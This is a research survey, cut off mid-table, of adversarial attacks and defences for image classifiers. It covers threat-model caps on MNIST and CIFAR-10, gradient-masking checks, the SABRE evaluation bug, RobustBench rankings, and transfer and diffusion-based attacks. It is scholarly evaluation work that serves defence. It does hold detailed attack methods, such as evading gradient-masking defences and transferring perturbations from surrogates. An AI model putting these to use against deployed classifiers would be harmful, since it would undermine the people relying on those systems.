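Developers who use adversarial training must first choose which perturbations to train against, usually those within a single cap. The best-studied example is the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 for a cap of 0.3. Other researchers have since attacked it under other norms and with no cap at all, and they disagree about what its failures against these attacks mean.

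### Accuracy at a cap of 0.3 and just above it

After ordinary training, a small network labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% when they were attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues then trained it on examples generated by projected gradient descent with 40 steps of size 0.01. It then labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and its accuracy under attacks capped at 0.3 depended on how long the attacker searched.

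| White-box attack at a cap of 0.3 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

The last figure has held up well. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites 88.79% as the lowest accuracy found by then. The model did as well or better at bounds below 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

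The drop probably has to do with MNIST's pixel values. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Under a cap of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a white one can fall to at most 0.7. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes the attack everywhere except in that 6%. An ordinary network with rounded inputs was about as robust as the one from Mądry and colleagues.

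Tramèr and Boneh's network seems to have learned a similar trick. They point out that nearly all the filters in its first layer have tiny weights, while three have a single large weight each. Each of these three filters responds to one pixel at a time, and the unit behind it switches on only when that pixel passes a threshold. Perturbations within the 0.3 cap never switch these units on or off. Training at that bound does not push the thresholds much further out, which would explain why the protection ends so abruptly.

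### Elastic-net attacks without the cap

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack the model in a public competition, with every change limited to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and kept only the pixel range. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, minimises

b · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

which is Carlini and Wagner's objective with an added ℓ1 term. This term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. EAD keeps their confidence setting, the minimum lead for the wrong label.

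Sharma and Chen built each perturbation on three undefended networks of the same design, without using the defended model's gradients, and then tried it on the defended model with 1,000 test digits. For projected gradient descent (PGD), they raised the cap in steps of 0.1 and reported the lowest cap that gave the highest success, which was 0.6 for targeted attacks and 0.8 for untargeted ones. The sizes in the table are averages over successful untargeted attacks.

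| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 50 | 92.9% | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 27.4% | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 85.8% | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

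We can learn almost nothing about the model from the PGD row. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9. The PGD perturbation is 13.3, so the attacker could typically have substituted a different digit with a smaller change. EAD's changes are much smaller in total. Even at confidence 50, their average ℓ1 norm is 57.7, whereas changing all 784 pixels by the permitted 0.3 gives 235. But EAD turns some pixels from black to white or the reverse, which the competition's rules prohibited.

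Sharma and Chen conclude that the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of visible distortion. In their example pictures, PGD leaves obvious noise when no pixel may change by more than 0.3, while EAD's digits look cleaner even though their largest pixel changes are much bigger. They did not test this with viewers, and nobody checked that the digits in the table were still readable.

They also tried to train the defence for larger caps.

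| Cap in training and testing | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on original digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

The 11.35% matches the share of 1s among the MNIST test digits, so the network had evidently learned to answer "1" to everything. Sharma and Chen find this understandable because the distortion at such caps is so visible. At a cap of 0.4, though, rounding would still restore every black and white pixel, so a good classifier should be possible and the training is probably at fault. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) likewise finds that training stalls above a cap of about 0.35, and proposes different starting weights to get past it.

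### Did the defence fail?

Under the rules most evaluators accept, EAD did not break the defence. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the threat model a defence states. They consider work that openly goes outside it useful research but not a break, and they give Sharma and Chen's study as an example. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and no attack in the competition's format has brought the model's accuracy anywhere near zero.

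Schott and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the network had not learned what digits look like. Their Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the model errs, then resets the altered pixels one at a time, keeping each reset if the model still errs. The perturbations that fooled the defended model were as small as those that fooled undefended networks, whether measured by the ℓ2 norm or by the number of changed pixels. The model also confidently labelled images that people can't recognise as digits. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating a digit by 20° before a capped attack was enough to evade the model.

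Both readings can be right, because they concern different claims. The claim about the cap held up, but later attacks contradicted Mądry and colleagues' other claim, that their model kept "quite good accuracy" at an ℓ2 norm of 4.5. They had tested it with projected gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the model with a median ℓ2 norm of 3.24, and a stronger attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) did so with a median of only 1.15. The model therefore fails on about half the digits at 1.15, and on at least as many at 4.5.

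Tramèr and Boneh attribute the earlier attacks' difficulties to the same thresholds that protect the model inside its cap. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.15 can push 14 pixels over a threshold by moving each by 0.3, or five by moving each by 0.5. The gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose, because a unit that is switched off doesn't react to small changes. An attacker under a cap doesn't have to choose, because it can move every pixel.

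### Raising the bound until every attack succeeds

Researchers also test models beyond the stated bound to find out whether the attack works at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that a defence is hiding useful gradients from the attacker instead of removing the successful perturbations:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
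- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack without a bound succeeds on fewer than 100% of inputs;
- random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger bound does not raise the success rate.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turned these into a checklist. They also asked for a plot of the attack's success rate against the bound, extended until the rate reaches 100%.

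The check's precise threshold is a cap of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn any image grey by setting δ_i = 0.5 − x_i. Since x_i lies between 0 and 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.5. Every test image can then become the same grey picture, and a deterministic classifier must give them all the same label. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.35% on MNIST. The network that answered "1" to everything was thus the best possible defence at a cap of 0.5, but not at 0.4.

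Smaller caps can cause the same conflict for particular pairs of images. If two images with different labels differ by at most twice the cap at every pixel, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, and the model must misclassify at least one of them. A cap of 0.3 is enough for any two differently labelled photographs whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8. It is rarely enough for two MNIST digits, because there is usually some pixel where one is black and the other is white. High robust accuracy at 0.3 is therefore possible on MNIST but would be suspicious on many sets of photographs.

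Mądry and colleagues used the argument about grey images against an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a cap of 0.7. In their own evaluation, they ran all five of Athalye and colleagues' tests and found none of the warning signs. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) describes another defence that passed. As the cap was raised from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-100, a ten-step attack eventually succeeded on every image.

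Passing this check is weak evidence, however, because an attack can be far too weak at 8/255 and still succeed at 0.5, where almost any large change works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist.

### A reported accuracy of 93% at a cap of 0.5

SABRE, a defence that processes each input before passing it to a classifier, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at a cap of 0.5, which is impossible because changes of that size can turn every image the same grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and screenshots of the SABRE paper, and the model identified both problems.

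The cause was one line in the evaluation code. Athalye and colleagues had devised a method called BPDA for attacking defences that contain steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It runs the step normally but substitutes the gradient of a similar, smoother function. SABRE's processing already had a usable gradient, so BPDA replaced it with a less accurate one. When Carlini removed BPDA from the evaluation, accuracy on MNIST at a cap of 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack's success rate rose from the 11% reported in the paper to 100%.

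SABRE's developers then released three revised versions. One added a rounding step whose computed gradient pointed away from successful perturbations. Another used a rounding step with no gradient, so projected gradient descent made no progress and accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. When the attack ignored the rounding, accuracy fell to 0%. Against the last version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve.

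The evaluation also understated the accuracy of adversarial training, the rival defence, reporting 30% on MNIST at a perturbation bound of 0.3 when the correct figure is around 90%. A reader who knew the results of Mądry and colleagues could have spotted the error without running any code.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks with a cap of 0.031, or about 8/255. But perturbations made on a different model cut this to 67%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests that the defence hides its gradients. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's gradient with that of a smooth approximation and reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training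 alone. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on hidden gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially.

### What a cap guarantees under other norms

If a model were certified for a cap of 0.3 on MNIST, the certificate would cover some perturbations with ℓ2 norms as high as 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. It would cover all perturbations only up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.3, because changing a single pixel by 0.31 leaves the box. The limit for the ℓ1 norm is also 0.3, for the same reason. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the box contains perturbations with ℓ2 norms of up to 1.74, but it contains all perturbations only up to a norm of 0.03.

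Trained models usually do better than this minimum, but nobody can predict from the cap by how much. The MNIST model's median of 1.15 lies between 0.3 and 8.4, much closer to 0.3. Xu and Yang's CIFAR-10 model, also trained for a cap, kept only 7.6% accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack. Tramèr and Boneh made MNIST models resistant to ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks by training directly on those attacks.

Covering the whole 0.3 box with an ℓ2 defence is no easier, because the defence would need a radius of 8.4, and at that distance many digits are close to becoming a different digit.

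*Auto-ART* (2026) applies attacks under all three norms to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and argues that this reveals failures that testing under a single norm would miss. Its ℓ2 attacks are DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, and its only ℓ1 attack is EAD. Stronger attacks exist for both norms, so the models are probably less robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2 than these tests suggest.

### One cap for every model

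RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at a cap of 8/255. The table shows some entries from April 2026. AutoAttack provides the standard score, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which decides the rank.

| Model | Original images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2nd: the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
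| 16th: neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79th: Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 94th: k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 99th: ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues first. On the harder CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader correctly labels 75.22% of the original images and 42.67% under AutoAttack.

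Because the test data and the perturbation cap stay the same, the ranking can show real progress. Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since the model of Mądry and colleagues, and accuracy on original images has risen too. The leading network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so a model's rank reflects its training data as well as its training method.

Defences can be compared fairly only if they are tested under the same bound and with the same effective attack. MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network, would rank first on its AutoAttack score, but an attack that replaces the operator's gradient lowers that score by 2.18 points, enough to lose first place. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and only part of AutoAttack. Its results are useful for comparing its own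 models with each other, but they aren't comparable with RobustBench's.

The ranking also may not hold at other caps. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' model with their own, which measures how well an image fits a learned model of each digit. Mądry's model was ahead at 0.3, but a version of Schott's model with rounded pixels would have been ahead at 0.35. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the bound and against the number of attack steps or queries.

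Defences that raise robust accuracy also lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds undefended reference models, which RobustBench largely lacks, and finds that recent defences have come closer to them in accuracy on these images. The gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. A developer who expects few attacks may care more about this loss than about a higher robustness ranking.

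### Attacks with no numerical limit

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to bounded attacks in *NatADiff*, arguing that they don't resemble the errors models make in ordinary use. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may mislabel an unperturbed image of a shark lying on sand.

The paper defines three kinds of adversarial image using an oracle, a perfect human judge. Let f(x) be the model's label for an image x and O(x) the oracle's. An unconstrained adversarial image is any x for which f(x) ≠ O(x). A constrained one must also lie within a distance ε of a natural image. A natural adversarial image is a real, unaltered image that the model misclassifies.

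NatADiff generates new images designed to resemble those natural errors. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, two influences steer the result. One comes from the diffusion model itself, in the direction

(1 − μ)ω · v_y + μρ · v_(y∩t),

where v_y leads towards pictures of the true class y, and v_(y∩t) towards pictures that combine y with the wrong class t. The numbers ω and ρ set the strength of each part. With μ = 0 the model aims for an ordinary picture of y, and a higher μ mixes in more features of t.

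The other influence is the gradient of the attacked classifier. Used alone, it tends to add only a small perturbation to the picture that would have appeared without it, so an attack with no stated limit can still end up inside a small box. To avoid this, NatADiff computes the gradient from the classifier's average scores on several transformed versions of the picture. Fine pixel patterns often stop fooling the classifier after a rotation or a crop, so the gradient favours visible features of the wrong class.

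Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff has white-box success comparable to that of the best existing attacks, and transfers better. These rates don't show whether it is stronger or weaker than a capped attack. Suppose an attacker asks for 100 pictures of class y and the classifier answers t on 90 of them. If people see t in 30 of those 90, the classifier was right about those 30 and made only 60 errors, so counting all 90 as successes would give a rate of 90% instead of 60%. NatADiff is particularly prone to this problem because it deliberately adds features of t.

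A small cap largely avoids the need for people to check the labels, since changes of 8/255 seldom alter what people see. That reason no longer holds at a cap of 0.5, and EAD's rate of 99.6% without a cap needs a human check, as do NatADiff's results. Even with verified labels, the rates would have different denominators, because a capped attack starts from a fixed set of test images, while a generator creates its own and can produce more of the kind that the model tends to misclassify.

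*How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks included human experiments and that none of those had statistically significant results. Viewers in the later study by Fazlija and colleagues noticed the changes, but a visibly altered picture of a bird can still show a bird. Whether the original label still applies matters more for judging the model than whether people notice the change.

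The main argument for bounded attacks is that they make claims testable. One successful attack can refute a claim such as "90% accuracy at a cap of 0.031 against an attacker with full access", as happened to SABRE. Bounded attacks also find rare failures that random tests miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. Even a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

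Testing with unrestricted attacks makes more sense than testing within a bound when the attacker does not care about the numerical size of a change. A malware author needs the program to keep working, and someone evading an image filter needs viewers to recognise the picture. In these settings, a high score at 8/255 is little evidence that a defence will hold, though a low score is still reason for concern.

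## Attacks carried from one image classifier to another

An attacker who can't see a target's weights can optimise a perturbation on a surrogate and hope that it transfers to the target. Attackers now use surrogates against vision-language models as well as classifiers. The bounds shape the perturbation found on the surrogate and limit how strongly it can affect the target. Szegedy and colleagues showed with digit images that enlarging a perturbation helps it transfer, but looser bounds can also weaken transfer, as in the earlier example with two linear models.

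### How a cap can help an attack transfer

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 against a linear surrogate with weights (3, 1, −1), ignoring the pixel range. Without a cap on each element, the attacker changes only the first element, by 0.3. With a cap of 0.1 per element, the attacker changes all three by 0.1, which uses the whole budget. The table shows how much each perturbation raises the surrogate's score and the scores of two possible targets.

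| Perturbation | Surrogate (3, 1, −1) | Target A (1, 2, −1) | Target B (2, 0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap: (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cap of 0.1: (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The cap weakens the attack on the surrogate and on target B but strengthens it on target A. If every label flips at a rise of 0.35, both perturbations fool the surrogate, but only the uncapped one fools B and only the capped one fools A.

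The uncapped attacker relies on the surrogate's ranking of the weights, which is wrong for A, where the second element matters most. The capped attacker needs only the signs of the weights, which are the same in all three models. On B, the first element is the most important, so the capped attacker wastes some of its budget by spreading it across other elements.

Whether a cap helps on average depends on how much the surrogate's largest weight exceeds the others in magnitude. Suppose the target's weights equal the surrogate's plus independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's label flips when its score rises by 0.2. With surrogate weights (3, 1, −1), the uncapped perturbation fools 99% of such targets and the capped one 96%. With surrogate weights (1.2, 1, −1), the uncapped perturbation fools 70% and the capped one 76%. The cap spreads the budget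 across inputs, which lets some of the errors cancel out. In the second case, this helps more than concentrating the budget on the input with the largest weight, because that weight is only slightly larger than the others.

### Maximum confidence within a limit

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied attacks that go as far past the surrogate's decision boundary as the limits allow. For a classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and a surrogate score f that is positive for the first label, the attacker solves

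maximise −y · f(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

The box here limits the altered input x′, so subtracting x_i from the bounds on x′_i gives the bounds on the change to element i. The attacker can leave a pixel unchanged by setting both of its bounds to its original value. The attack uses projected gradient descent and searches for the best step size at each iteration. On non-linear models, it also runs from a second starting point, which is an example of the other class projected onto the allowed set.

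The smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate may not fool a target whose boundary is further away or runs in a different direction. Suppose the surrogate and target A each change their label when their score rises by 1. The smallest successful perturbation of the surrogate under the ℓ2 norm is (3, 1, −1)/11, with length 0.30. It raises A's score by 0.55, so the attacker has to make it 1.83 times as long to fool A, which brings its length to 0.55. An attacker who knew A's weights could fool A with a perturbation of length 0.41.

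Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter, usually written κ, adds this kind of margin. Their attack normally stops once the wrong label has the highest score, but with κ above zero it continues until that label's score exceeds the next highest by κ. If the score in the example measures this difference, a κ of 0.83 makes the perturbation just long enough to fool A.

Raising the confidence parameter κ improves transfer by increasing the size of the perturbation, as in Sharma and Chen's EAD attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model. The effect of a given κ also varies between networks. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its labels unchanged but halves the extra distance needed for the wrong class's score to lead by κ.

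### Three measures of transfer

Demontis and colleagues relate transfer to three quantities:

- the size of the target's gradient, which limits how much any small perturbation can raise its loss;
- the alignment of the two models' gradients, measured by the cosine of the angle between them;
- the variability of the surrogate's loss when the attacker trains it on different samples of the same kind of data.

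If the target's loss is close to linear, a perturbation made on the surrogate under an ℓ2 limit of ε raises it by

ε · (size of the target's gradient) · (alignment).

An attacker with full access to the target has an alignment of 1. In the example, the cosine between the surrogate's weights and A's is 0.74, which is also the ratio of the two lengths (0.41/0.55).

The formula omits the box, although the attack includes one. Under a cap, the formula also needs a different measure of alignment, because the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. These match the signs of A's gradient, so with a cap and no box, the transferred attack would be as good as one made on A itself, even though the cosine between the two gradients is 0.74.

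The variability of the loss matters because an attacker changes the image to move towards a peak of the surrogate's loss. If that peak appears only with one particular training sample, the target probably doesn't have it.

### Simple surrogates and complex targets

To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They used six types of model, including linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a complex and a simpler version of each type, usually making the simpler one by penalising large weights. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker never queried the target. They varied the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation from 0 to 5.

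Perturbations from simpler surrogates transferred better on average, most clearly at a limit of 2. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well. Simpler targets were harder to fool than complex ones of the same type and had smaller gradients. Perturbations also transferred better when the two models' gradients were more closely aligned, but an attacker can't measure this alignment without access to the target.

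The simpler surrogates needed larger perturbations before they misclassified an image. A complex model's loss has many peaks, some so close to the original image that a small change can reach them. Those small changes are the least likely to transfer, so choosing a surrogate because it is easy to fool can be a mistake.

The type of limit also affected which targets were vulnerable. Random forests did badly on digits when the attack was under an ℓ2 limit. One tree classified a digit as an 8 whenever a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in every tree.

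The same type of model was much more robust on Android malware. The attacker could only add features, so every lower bound was 0, and the limit of 30 additions per app was an ℓ1 budget. Such a small number of changes rarely affects all the trees. The two experiments also used different data, but this explanation suggests that a forest's robustness under one kind of limit is poor evidence of its robustness under another.

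### An upper bound on transfer

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved an upper bound on how often a targeted attack can transfer. They count a transfer only if both models labelled the original correctly and both give the altered input the attacker's label t. For an ℓ2 limit of ε, the probability is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

The quantities are:

- ξ_F and ξ_G, the average losses of the surrogate F and the target G on unaltered inputs;
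- ℓ_min, the smallest loss for label t that either model has on any unaltered input;
- B, a limit on the length of either model's gradient at any input;
- S, the largest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients for any input and label;
- β, a limit on how fast either gradient can change from one input to another.

The bound holds only if B and β exist for both models and ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The proof works because, if the models' gradients differ enough in direction, a single perturbation must be poorly aligned with at least one of them.

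The table shows how the bound loosens for two accurate models, each with an average loss of 0.05, when ℓ_min = 2, B = 1 and β = 0.5.

| ℓ2 limit ε | Gradients always at right angles (S = 0) | Gradients sometimes identical in direction (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.75 | 22.8% | 45.7% |
| 0.9 | over 100% | does not apply |

At small perturbation limits, the similarity of the gradients hardly affects the guarantee. It matters most just before the guarantee stops being informative. These increases are in the guarantee, and actual transfer may be far below it.

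The guarantee is hard to use at the caps common in image attacks. A cap of c on each of d values allows an ℓ2 norm of up to c√d. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that is 6.1 at a cap of 4/255 and 24.3 at 16/255. At a norm of 24.3, the bound requires B to be less than about a fortieth of ℓ_min, even with gradients at right angles. This condition is harder to meet if even one image already resembles class t, because that image makes ℓ_min small for the whole dataset.

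Yang and colleagues used the result to train ensembles, groups of networks that classify together, so that an attack on one member would seldom fool the others. When training penalised only the similarity of the members' gradients, projected gradient descent reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 0% on MNIST at a cap of 0.1. When training also kept the gradients small around each image, robust accuracy was 93%.

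Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use an untargeted version of the bound with a separate fraction for each model. They argue that a target whose gradient changes quickly is harder to attack by transfer, and report that a lower learning rate, which produces such targets, improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. Their formula alone doesn't support this argument, because with everything else fixed, a faster-changing gradient makes the denominator smaller and the bound looser. The bound tightens only if the two models' gradients also become different enough to outweigh this effect.

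Their advice also conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler targets are safer. Both could be right for different models. In the linear formula, the gain depends on the target's gradient size multiplied by the alignment, and a rougher target may have a larger gradient but poorer alignment.

### From 16/255 to 4/255

The 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial attacks and defences allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, and many transfer studies have used that cap since. It is four times the 4/255 cap that RobustBench uses to rank ImageNet models, so the largest possible gain in a linear score is also four times as large if we ignore the pixel range. The larger cap makes the noise easier to see, especially in areas of even colour, where neighbouring values that start out equal can end up 32 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, about an eighth of the range.

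Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, criticise black-box studies for combining large caps with undefended targets. They tested 13 attacks on ImageNet models with a cap of 4/255. LGV, a transfer attack that uses many slight variations of one surrogate, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020. Reducing the cap to 4/255 therefore isn't enough to stop transfer to an undefended network.

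They also found that defences designed to withstand AutoAttack generally resisted black-box attacks. This makes sense under a fixed cap, because a white-box attacker could have chosen any perturbation that is transferred from a surrogate. If no perturbation in the box fools a model on a given image, a transferred one won't either.

### Searching for the smallest cap that transfers

In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the small size of minimum-distance perturbations with the better transfer of attacks that use their full size cap. HORNET runs an ordinary capped attack on the surrogate and tests the result on the target. If it fails, HORNET doubles the cap and runs the attack again. After a success, it repeatedly halves the interval between a cap that failed and one that worked. It may query the target up to 20 times per image.

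The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for perturbations made on an undefended network. "Line search" is an earlier method that tries caps from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. Line search and HORNET both use projected gradient descent here.

| Attack | The surrogate itself | Certified network | Confidence-calibrated network | k-winners-take-all | Adversarially trained WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
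| FAB | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| FMN | 100% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Line search | 100% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| HORNET | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

In the first four rows, the smallest perturbations transfer badly to defended targets. FAB and FMN were among the best at finding small perturbations against the surrogate, but those perturbations almost never fooled the other networks.

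HORNET's high rates are less impressive than they look, partly because it could raise the cap to 1.0, while the line search could only go to 0.3. At any cap of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image grey, so the rates don't show how well HORNET would do at a particular cap. HORNET also used feedback from the target, whereas the minimum-distance attacks had one attempt without it.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, warn that such comparisons can make older attacks look weaker than they are. They review 164 black-box attacks, separating attackers who can query the target from those who can't, and show that some claimed improvements disappear when the newer and older attacks work under the same assumptions. Here, an attacker with 20 queries could also enlarge FAB's or FMN's perturbations until one transferred.

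An attack can fail to transfer even when the size of its perturbation is effectively unlimited. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues raised the ℓ1 limit to 150,528, enough to turn any photograph into any other. Their best ℓ1 attack, using an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, still fooled three adversarially trained targets on only 37.1%, 41.3% and 10.3% of images. Since a successful perturbation always exists within that limit, the attack failed on the other images because it didn't find one using the surrogate.

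When they used several surrogates and kept the smallest perturbation that transferred, the rates rose to 96.1%, 98.2% and 54.4%. The extra surrogates included adversarially trained networks and gave the attacker more attempts, so either could explain the improvement.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

A robust network is harder to attack, but perturbations made on it can transfer better to other networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as surrogates and as targets. They made perturbations on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a cap of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, averages the gradient over a series of images that run from black to the full photograph. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower values mean better transfer.

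| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target, by 35 points against adversarially trained targets and 6 points against ordinary ones.

The two columns are harder to compare because adversarial training had already lowered accuracy on unaltered images. After this training, DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B7, MobileNetV3-Large and NASNetLarge, for example, labelled between 59% and 69% of unaltered images correctly. Some of the errors behind the 13.16% were therefore present before the attack.

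The study also tests the robust targets at a cap of 16/255, eight times the cap they were trained with (2/255). A white-box attack at 5/255 already reduced the accuracy of the same four networks to between 6% and 13%. Their low accuracy at 16/255 therefore doesn't show that robust surrogates defeat robust models within the limit those models were trained for.

Djilani and colleagues provide better evidence on that question because they used a perturbation bound of 4/255. Using robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points on average across attacks and targets. For BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights after querying the target, the success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

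Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same visible parts of objects. In a picture of an ostrich, the head, body and legs influenced a robust DenseNet most, while an ordinary one responded more to feather texture and background. Such pictures illustrate the idea but don't test it. The results also fit the earlier finding that attacks made on simple surrogates with smooth losses transfer well, since adversarial training tends to smooth the loss around each image.

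They conclude that wider use of adversarial training could put other models at greater risk by giving attackers better surrogates. Publishing a robust model's weights does make this possible. But denying attackers robust surrogates would do little to protect an ordinary target, because ordinary surrogates already reduced its accuracy to 32.88% at this cap.

### An attack without a pixel cap

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares capped and unrestricted attacks on the same photographs, surrogates and targets. Its attack uses a diffusion model that works on a compressed representation of the image. It moves this representation 20 of the model's 50 steps towards noise, perturbs it, and reverses the steps to produce a new picture. The perturbation affects only low frequencies, which carry broad shapes rather than fine texture. The attack raises the surrogate's loss while penalising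 LPIPS, the network-based measure of visual difference.

The attack sets no bound on the pixels, but its search implicitly bounds the perturbation in the compressed representation. The search takes 20 signed steps of size 0.01, so if it starts from zero, no element of the perturbation can exceed 0.2 in magnitude. The model then turns these small changes into coordinated changes across many pixels, which can be much larger than a typical pixel cap.

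The table compares IDATA with DI-FGSM, a capped attack that randomly resizes and pads the image while optimising, and PI-FGSM, a capped attack that spreads its changes over patches. ACA, DiffAttack and DiffAdvMAP are earlier diffusion attacks. Each figure is an average success rate, in percent, across ten target networks. For Inception-v3, the paper's averages include the surrogate, so the table uses averages recalculated without it.

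| Attack | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Inception-v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B | LPIPS with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 40.5 | 26.4 | 45.8 | 30.9 | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM | 48.7 | 32.6 | 55.1 | 25.4 | 0.136 |
| ACA | 60.5 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 0.378 |
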